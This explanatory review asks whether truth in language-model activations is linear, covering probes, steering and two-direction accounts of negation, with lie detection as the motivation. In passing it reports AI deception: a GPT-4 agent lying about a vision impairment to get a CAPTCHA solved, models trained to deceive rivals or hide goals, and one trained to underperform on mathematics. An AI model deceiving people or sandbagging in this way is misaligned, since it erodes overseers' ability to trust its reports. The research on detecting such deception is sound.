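# Is truthfulness in language model representations linear, or does it need non-Euclidean geometry?

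## What would it mean for truth to be a direction, or to be curved?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. While it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal states, for every word. Researchers have found that a very simple formula applied to those numbers can often tell a true statement from a false one. Many concluded that such models represent truth as a direction, a fixed way of moving through the space of internal states that leads from false statements towards true ones. Later, some groups found several such directions, some found directions that change with the surrounding text, and some found internal states that lie on curved surfaces. If the space is curved, straight-line distance may be the wrong way to measure how far apart two internal states are. Information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats families of probability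 distributions as spaces with lengths and angles, offers other ways to measure distance.

This question matters in practice for lie detection. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. The agent's written reasoning revealed the lie. When such reasoning is unavailable or misleading, researchers could look for signs of lying in the model's internal numbers.

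### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Most work on truth takes activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

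Take the statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A researcher feeds each to the model and records the activation at the last token, usually the full stop. Only there has the model processed the whole sentence, since each token's activation depends on that token and those before it. Repeating this for several hundred cities gives a cloud of points, half of them with the label "true" and half with the label "false". A probe is a small classifier trained on such activations to predict the label. A linear probe computes

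score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of 4,096 weights, w·h is the sum of the products of their entries, and b is a constant. A positive score counts as "true". Logistic regression, the usual way to fit w and b, turns the score into a probability and picks the weights that make the known labels most likely. The difference-of-means probe skips the fitting: its w is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Either way, the points with score zero form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line on paper, and w stands at right angles to it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, use "truth direction" for exactly this perpendicular.

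Probes are commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If "Paris is in France" gets 2.1 and "Paris is in Japan" gets −0.4, the probe has ranked that pair correctly, and the AUROC is the share of all such pairs it ranks correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score false statements above true ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on the constant b, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still misclassify half the statements if its threshold is wrong.

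A good score on the training sentences is not enough to show that a model represents truth, because in 4,096 dimensions a hyperplane can split any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. Researchers therefore test probes on sentences held out from training. As a further control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and retrained their probes. The AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation came from the trained network rather than the probe.

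A probe can do well on held-out sentences of the same pattern by relying on incidental features they share with the training sentences. The harder test is transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of data works on another. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negations such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on the kind of sentence they were trained on. On the negations, at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a likely cause of such reversals is a feature like "close association", which "Paris" and "France" have whether or not the sentence contains "not".

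The linear representation hypothesis says that neural networks represent features of their input, including truth, as directions in activation space, a wording that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that it covers a strong version (all features are directions) and a weak one (some are). Known counterexamples contradict the strong version, while the weak one is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, layer, feature and data first. The hypothesis then states that there are weights W and a constant b for which W·h + b, where h is the activation vector, predicts the feature with an error below a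 stated tolerance. For truth, this means that a good linear probe exists.

### Four claims behind "truth is not linear"

The denial of the hypothesis is less tidy. "Truth is not linear" can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

Saying that truth is curved can mean that the best boundary between true and false activations is curved. This can be tested by training a more flexible classifier on the same activations and checking whether it separates true from false better than a linear one. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, does this with a small neural network of 128 hidden units. If the network has a substantially higher AUROC than logistic regression at the same layer, a single hyperplane misses part of the signal. The study also fits a difference-of-means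 probe to check whether the separation is there without any learned weights.

It can also mean that truth takes several directions. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from this result. A two-dimensional subspace can still have flat boundaries. Each linear probe has only one w, so researchers find a second direction only by comparing probes trained on different data, or by removing one direction and finding that another still works. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the 2022 wording had conflated the idea that a feature is one-dimensional with the idea that features add and scale as vectors do. Olah thinks the second idea is the one that matters, and a feature with several dimensions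 can satisfy it.

The third possibility is that the activations themselves lie on or near a curved manifold, a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Lee and colleagues list several examples from subjects other than truth: days of the week and months of the year form circles in GPT2-small and Mistral 7B, and numbers form spirals in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube gives it extrinsic curvature. The paper bends in the space around it, but distances along it don't change, and the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. A sphere also has intrinsic curvature, so the angles of a triangle drawn on it add up to more than 180 degrees, and nobody can flatten it without stretching it. Only intrinsic curvature makes the surface itself non-Euclidean, and a one-dimensional curve, such as the circle of weekdays, never has any.

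Finally, the claim may be about the metric, the rule that gives lengths and angles to small steps in a space. The ordinary Euclidean metric computes a step's length as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it does this at every point. One alternative is a fixed rescaling, which gives steps in some directions more weight than steps in others but still applies the same rule everywhere. Examples include whitening, which rescales activations until they vary equally in all directions, and the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this inner product as one invertible matrix that transforms the model's final internal states, together with the vectors for its possible next tokens, without changing any output probability.

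A fixed rescaling is still flat. It amounts to an invertible linear change of coordinates followed by ordinary measurement, and such a change turns straight lines into straight lines and hyperplanes into hyperplanes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the rule for probes. If each activation h becomes h′ = Ah + t, let the weights become w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the constant b′ = b − w′·t. Then

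w′·h′ + b′ = w·(A⁻¹Ah) + w′·t + b − w′·t = w·h + b

and every statement keeps its old score. No fixed metric can therefore make truth linearly readable where it was not, or spoil it where it was. What the metric does affect is the w that a given recipe arrives at. Logistic regression with the customary penalty on large weights is sensitive to it, because the penalty measures the length of w. The angle between two truth directions depends on it too: two vectors at right angles under one metric can be at 45 degrees under another. Anyone who argues from such an angle has chosen a metric, knowingly or not.

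The other kind of alternative is a metric that varies from point to point. The Fisher-Rao metric, which measures how easily one can tell two nearby probability distributions apart, usually varies in this way. Variation alone does not prove curvature, since an ordinary flat plane described by angle and distance from a centre also has a metric whose entries change with position. The space has intrinsic curvature only if no change of coordinates makes the metric constant. In that case, the shortest path between two points, called a geodesic, can differ from a straight line in any coordinates, and no fixed rescaling reproduces the distances along geodesics.

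### An arc and a square

Two toy cases show that the shape of the data and the shape of the boundary are independent. In the first, activations lie on the upper half of a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, with true statements on the right half of the arc and false ones on the left. The data are curved, but the boundary is a straight line, the vertical axis. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 gives every true point a positive score and every false point a negative one, for an AUROC of 1. The difference-of-means recipe finds the same direction, since the two class means lie at equal height on either side of the axis. The ends of the arc are π apart along the curve and 2 apart in a straight line, but this difference does not affect the classification.

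Bending can even make true and false easier to separate with a flat boundary. Suppose the middle third of the arc is true and both ends are false. A horizontal line at height 0.87 separates the middle from the ends. If the arc were straightened into a segment, no single threshold could do this. A straight line fails on the arc only when the labels alternate more often (true, false, true, false), because it can cross a circle at most twice.

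Now suppose the points are the four corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a corner is true if exactly one of its coordinates is 1 (the exclusive-or of the two). The points lie in a flat plane with the ordinary metric, but no line separates the classes. A linear probe with score w₁x + w₂y + b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for the true corners, and b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the false ones. Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. Every direction in the plane has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A curved boundary can separate the classes, for instance the curve where the score x + y − 2xy − ½ is zero. Stretching or shearing the plane by any fixed amount changes neither this result nor the one for the half-circle. The half-circle becomes part of an ellipse and a line still separates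 its classes, while the square becomes a parallelogram and no line separates the classes at its corners.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an experiment that parallels the square. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. The true bit is then the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the listener's role. If the activations held only those two quantities, each along its own direction, no linear probe could recover the bit. Yet after reward training taught Google's Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of listener reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer. The activations must therefore carry the bit along some further dimension. As Jayabahu points out, this may be less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may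 be reading a retained copy.

### Four things a probe may track

Regardless of geometry, a probe learns whatever examples with the same label have in common. The label "true" can mean that a statement is true in the world, that the model represents it as true, that the model's own answer is correct, or that the model is not lying. From here on, a falsehood is any untrue statement, and a lie is a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true.

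Imagine a model that reads a statement and must reply "true" or "false". In each case below the statement is false.

| The model reads | It replies | True in the world? | Represented as true? | Reply correct? | Reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Japan" | "False" | no | no | yes | no |
| "Paris is in Japan", with an instruction to deceive | "True" | no | no | no | yes |
| A claim about an obscure town, on which the model is mistaken | "True" | no | yes | no | no |
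| The same claim, with an instruction to deceive | "False" | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is a statement that the speaker believes is false but that happens to be true, and definitions differ on whether it counts as a lie. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) require a lie to be both false and believed false, which would exclude this case.

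Marks and Tegmark explicitly study only whether a statement is true of the world, not correct question answering, deception or compliance. For example, a model told to answer incorrectly complies by writing "Paris is in Egypt", but the sentence is still false. Because they chose statements so simple that the model very likely has them right, their data cannot separate what is true from what the model represents as true, or either from what most people believe. They did control for plausibility. The probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to a sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and at −0.63 for the negated sentences, so a probe that tracked probable text would fail on the negations.

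What a model "represents as true" is the hardest of the four to define. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if the state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A successful probe shows only that the state carries the information. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene by altering the activation and checking that the output changes to match.

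Most studies settle for a behavioural proxy. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ask the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, and treat a consistent answer as its default belief. By that standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it denies that the Earth is round, even though the denial fits its character. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a narrower rule for its training data, under which a reply is a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule is workable, but it ties lying to one kind of instruction, so the study also tests its probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model contradicting its own earlier self-description.

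When two labels agree throughout the training data, the data can't determine which one a probe learns to follow. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, so a probe trained on those trials to predict one has the same weights as a probe trained to predict the other. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the AUROCs of those weights against the two labels must add up to one. The probe trained on allies alone scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, while the probe trained on both roles scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still linearly readable, although the 0.006 alone might have suggested that the model had erased it or encoded it in a shape that a linear probe cannot follow.

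### What lie detection needs

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, which requires only a moderate correlation with lying. The strong hope is that it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95 percent confidence, enough for a safety case to rest on. On models prompted to lie, their two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities reached median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5. On models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

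More recent results are better. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.98 or more on every model except the smallest. They also detected false denials of a hidden goal with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight specially trained models, but only 0.63 on one trained to underperform at mathematics. The studies used different models, lies and measures, so the difference in their results doesn't measure progress. Probes did badly in some cases in both studies, and the remedy depends on the cause. A curved boundary needs a more flexible classifier, while several truth directions need more varied training data. A different metric might help if the activations lie on a curved surface, or if straight-line distance is a poor measure of which activations are alike.

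None of these would repair a probe that has learned the wrong label, and there is evidence that many have. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes, all linear, on data in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model must put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so the correct reply "(13)" breaks the instruction while the wrong reply "[11]" follows it. All eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. Another linear probe passed all three; its training data included elementary facts with answers that went against the instructions.

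## What is the evidence for a linear truth direction?

### A direction found without labels

Training a probe normally requires labels from people, who may be wrong or unable to check the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the model's activation at the last token of each. One of the two texts is true, but no label marks which one.

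The texts also differ in a trivial way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), picks the weights with the smallest average of

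loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

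Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one reply, and 83.7 percent for logistic regression with labels. When the prompt opened with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that a model can still represent the right answer internally when it gives a wrong one. The unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop, since Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

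CCS can find a direction correlated with truth without using labels. This does not establish that the direction represents truth, because a direction can also achieve a low loss by tracking any other property that exactly one text in each pair has, such as giving the answer most people would give.

### Pushing activations along the direction

If a model uses a truth direction, moving its activations along that direction should change its answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inference-Time Intervention* on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and two models derived from it. They applied a linear probe to the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The probes classified answers as true or false, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Many probes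 did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy.

Li and colleagues then chose the most accurate heads, typically 48, and changed their outputs at every token the model generated:

new output = output + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength. The score for an answer was its truth rating multiplied by its informativeness rating, so a model could not score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score of Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

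On LLaMA-7B they compared several choices of θ, each at its best strength. The score was 30.5 percent without intervention, 31.2 with random directions, 33.4 with CCS directions, 34.8 with the weights of the trained probes, and 42.3 with the difference of means. Random directions barely raised the score, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the larger gains. The probe weights steered much less well than the difference of means, even though they were fitted to classify.

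The best setting pushed by twenty standard deviations (α = 20). An effect from a push this large is evidence that the direction can influence answers, but weaker evidence that its ordinary variation does so without intervention. Pushing too hard also made the model decline to answer more often. The gains carried over modestly to other tests. Scores rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

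### Simple statements, pictures and transfer

TruthfulQA is deliberately confusing, and a probe trained on it could pick up much besides truth. Marks and Tegmark instead built datasets in which little varies except truth. Each follows a template: a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English one, or one number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger or smaller than another. Other datasets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have learned to detect the country instead of truth.

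Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and uses no labels. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters along the top two directions. Truth is therefore a large source of variation in these activations, though partly because Marks and Tegmark had removed most other sources. The plots project thousands of dimensions onto two, so they cannot show whether the activations curve in the rest. The direction from false to true also differed between some datasets. In the 13B model, it was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model it was the same for both.

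Transfer between datasets is stronger evidence for a truth direction. In both models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly. The two sets have almost no vocabulary in common, so the probes cannot have relied on topic. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true sentences tend to be improbable, so plausibility cannot be the whole explanation. However, a direction that represents whether a statement is commonly believed would transfer just as well.

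### Why the difference of means can steer better

Marks and Tegmark use a drawing to show how logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. A small numerical example shows the same problem. Suppose truth moves an activation along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature of strength s moves it along (1, 1). True statements then lie at (1 + s, s) and false ones at (−1 + s, s). Let s range evenly from −3 to 3 in both classes.

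The weights (1, −1) cancel the unrelated feature s, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. Logistic regression converges toward this direction. Scoring statements with the difference of means, (2, 0), gives an AUROC of only 0.78 because s also affects the score. However, adding (2, 0) turns a false statement's representation into exactly that of the matching true one. Adding (1, −1) also makes the statement true, but it lowers s by 1. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the best one for changing it, even when everything is linear.

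For the intervention itself, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two translation statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for the model to label. They added the truth direction to the activations near the end of a false third statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They scaled it so that, according to the probe, it would turn an average false statement into an average true one. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

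effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. For true statements, 1 means the model labelled them "FALSE" as confidently as false ones. All the test statements were Spanish translations, and none of the probes were trained on them.

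| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
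| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is the best evidence in the study because a direction computed from sentences about cities almost completely reverses the model's true/false labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment on the 13B model with its own software and obtained 0.88 and 0.98.

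The last two rows support a truth direction less clearly. On the 13B model, the direction from number comparisons classifies translations almost perfectly but has an effect of only 0.26 on false ones. The direction from likely text is a poor guide to truth in general, yet its effect is 0.70. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation data, but they leave the question open. An intervention shows that a direction influences the model's verdict, but other tests are needed to show what the direction represents.

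### Which models have a consistent direction

Marks and Tegmark studied one family of models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* has since examined fourteen small models from six families and found the signal "real but bounded". A single axis falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts a model cannot produce grows. Bao and colleagues asked whether capability matters within the Llama family. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negations, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

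| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models, whereas earlier critics had blamed the probes. Their reason is that all four kinds of probe, including a small neural network, performed about equally on the stronger models. The pattern supports their explanation, but their threshold for success is low. An AUROC of 0.55 would count as a success yet be useless for detecting lies, so "6 of 6" shows that the direction is present and not reversed, but not that it is reliable.

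They trained probes on simple statements of both kinds and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B in new settings. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on three topics. The probes also transferred to exam questions and trivia, where the input is a question with a proposed answer. On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrongly answered examples earlier in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests the probes respond to the final answer rather than to the general accuracy of the text.

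Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter trivia answers sampled from a model, 55.3 percent of which were correct. The probe classified 80.3 percent of the answers as true, and 64.1 percent of these were correct. It therefore kept about 93 percent of the correct answers, but also about 65 percent of the wrong ones. The truth signal transfers to these answers, but the probe is a weak filter at this threshold. Poulis and colleagues find that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and much less reliable when it must first compute intermediate results.

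### Information that a model has and information that it uses

Bao and colleagues did no interventions and say the causal role of their directions is unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, applies the same caution to every result based only on probes, because later layers may never use a property even when a probe reads it correctly.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the models' answers, though probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer changed the answers.

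In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied 25 cases in which Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model, repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the correct answer was still detectable in its activations. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 cases, but removing the direction used by a truth probe with 77 percent accuracy restored it in none. They conclude that a linearly readable signal need not control what a model writes.

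The conclusion is right in general, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Removing a truth direction deletes information about truth, so there is little reason to expect more truthful answers. Pushing activations along the direction, as Li and colleagues did, would be a fairer test. Another weakness is that Davide and Collovà removed the direction given by the weights of a logistic regression, which may not remove the signal. In the example above, the average true and false activations still differ after deleting (1, −1), but not after deleting (1, 0).

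Steering also failed, or only partly worked, in two other studies. In the game where a model deceives its rivals, Jayabahu pushed activations along a direction from which the secret bit could be read perfectly. With small pushes, the model told rivals the truth in none of 1,000 trials, but it had told them the truth in none before steering either, so the test could have detected only an increase in truth-telling. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that linear probes separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982 in a safety-critical classification task. The most successful steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards that the model had missed, and it made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected.

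*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a general truth direction with directions specific to one kind of truthfulness, and finds that the specific ones steer the model substantially better. A lie detector doesn't need a direction that steers the model, because it only has to read the signal. A signal that the model never uses could still reliably indicate lying, but nothing would tie it to the model's behaviour, so it might disappear in a new setting while the model continued to lie.

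### How predicting the next word could create the direction

None of these experiments explains why a network trained to continue text would separate true from false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the separation helps with prediction because false claims tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.1 percent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false claim can therefore predict the next claim better.

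They built the smallest model in which this could happen. It reads sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first pair and then decide how confidently to predict the last token. If there are very many attributes, the check reduces the average prediction error by

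−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The gain is small, but training can still use it.

The toy model checks whether a subject and attribute match by cancellation. Its single attention layer adds up contributions from the first subject and the first attribute. The subject contributes the vector of its correct attribute minus its own vector. The attribute contributes the vector of the subject it belongs to minus its own vector. These contributions cancel for a true pair but not for a false one, so a false pair produces a longer activation. With all coefficients equal to 1, the squared length at the first attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one.

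The model then applies normalization, a standard step in language models, which here divides each activation by its length. Every activation contains a component of size 1 that marks the token's position. After the division, this component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.64 on this single coordinate separates them. The division also makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair, so this model uses the truth signal in its predictions.

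Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate the classes before normalization. A sphere around the origin can separate them, because true activations are shorter vectors. After normalization, all activations lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. As in the half-circle example, a linear probe can be perfect even when the data are curved.

With ρ at 0.99, a fully trainable version of the model memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches. Truth became linearly readable abruptly, and only after about 7,500 batches. The result requires neighbouring statements that are true or false together, facts that the model can memorize, and a normalization step. When training included no false sequences, the fully trainable version never developed the signal. In this setup, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, so the theory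 applies equally to widespread false beliefs.

Evidence from larger models supports the toy model's premise better than its mechanism. Llama-3-8B assigned the correct last word of a factual sentence 4.55 times lower probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding three times the difference-of-means vector at layer 11 tended to raise that probability. Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and trained probes to tell whether the preceding context was true. The probes' AUROC rose from 0.38 before the model was trained to 0.83 at the end of its training, more gradually than in the toy model. They found no sign that normalization produced the separation between true and false contexts, which built up across many layers.

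## Is there one truth direction or several?

### Why "not" breaks a probe

A truth direction that carries over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish vocabulary could still be one of several. Early evidence for this came from negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on Meta's LLaMA-30B using true and false statements about animals, inventions, chemical elements and other topics. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about scientific facts, a topic absent from the probes' training data, depending on the layer. They then negated such statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing.

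More varied training data helped only a little. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 labelled negations of statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53 and 60 percent. The probes performed poorly even though they were four-layer neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries. Levinstein and Herrmann suspect that such probes learn something that merely accompanies truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation".

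CCS, the method that needs no labels, did no better. Trained on pairs of a statement and its negation, it reached 50 to 57 percent accuracy, where 50 is the minimum because only the more accurate of its two readings counts. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", which satisfies the CCS loss as well as detecting truth does. Subtracting each group's average activation should have hidden this difference. With a linear probe, the subtraction would at least have equalized the groups' average scores before they were converted to probabilities. But this probe had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so it could use differences that remained after the averages were equalized.

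### Four sentences and two directions

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with two directions. Along the general direction, g, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whatever their wording. Along the flipping direction, f, the sides swap when the statement contains "not". Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. After subtracting the average activation of affirmative or negated statements, whichever applies, what remains is roughly

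τ·g + τ·p·f

| Statement | τ (true?) | p (affirmative?) | Position along g | Position along f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "Paris is in Japan" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Japan" | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 exactly when the sentence mentions both Paris and France. The flipping direction may therefore have little to do with truth. It could be the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, which doesn't change when the word "not" is added.

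A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction 2(g + f). Its score for a negated statement is

2τ(g + f)·(g − f) = 2τ(|g|² − |f|²)

where |g| and |f| are the lengths of the two vectors. If f is longer than g, the probe ranks every negated statement the wrong way round. If they are equally long, it can only guess, and if g is longer, it transfers correctly. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels f and leaves 2g. When g and f are at right angles, this one direction separates true from false in all four rows of the table, so two directions in the data do not require two probes or a curved boundary.

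Bürger and colleagues found the same plane in models from the Llama and Gemma families. Their classifier, which estimates both directions from simple statements, detected lies in more realistic conversations with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. They don't claim that g is a basic feature of the model, and it could be a combination of other features.

### The plane is a passing stage

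Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, layer 12 for Llama-3-8B. Poulis and colleagues repeated the measurement at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, computing how much of the truth-related variance (the variation that goes with the true and false labels) lies along each direction.

| Layer | Flipping direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
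| 16 and later | shrinking | larger |

The formula above predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank negated ones backwards at layer 7 and correctly in the later layers. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern, with AUROC near 0 at layers 4 to 10 and good transfer in later layers. They conclude that the plane with two equal directions reflects a transition inside the model rather than a universal property of truth. Plausibly, early layers represent that Paris and France belong together, and later layers combine this with the word "not". The variances are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

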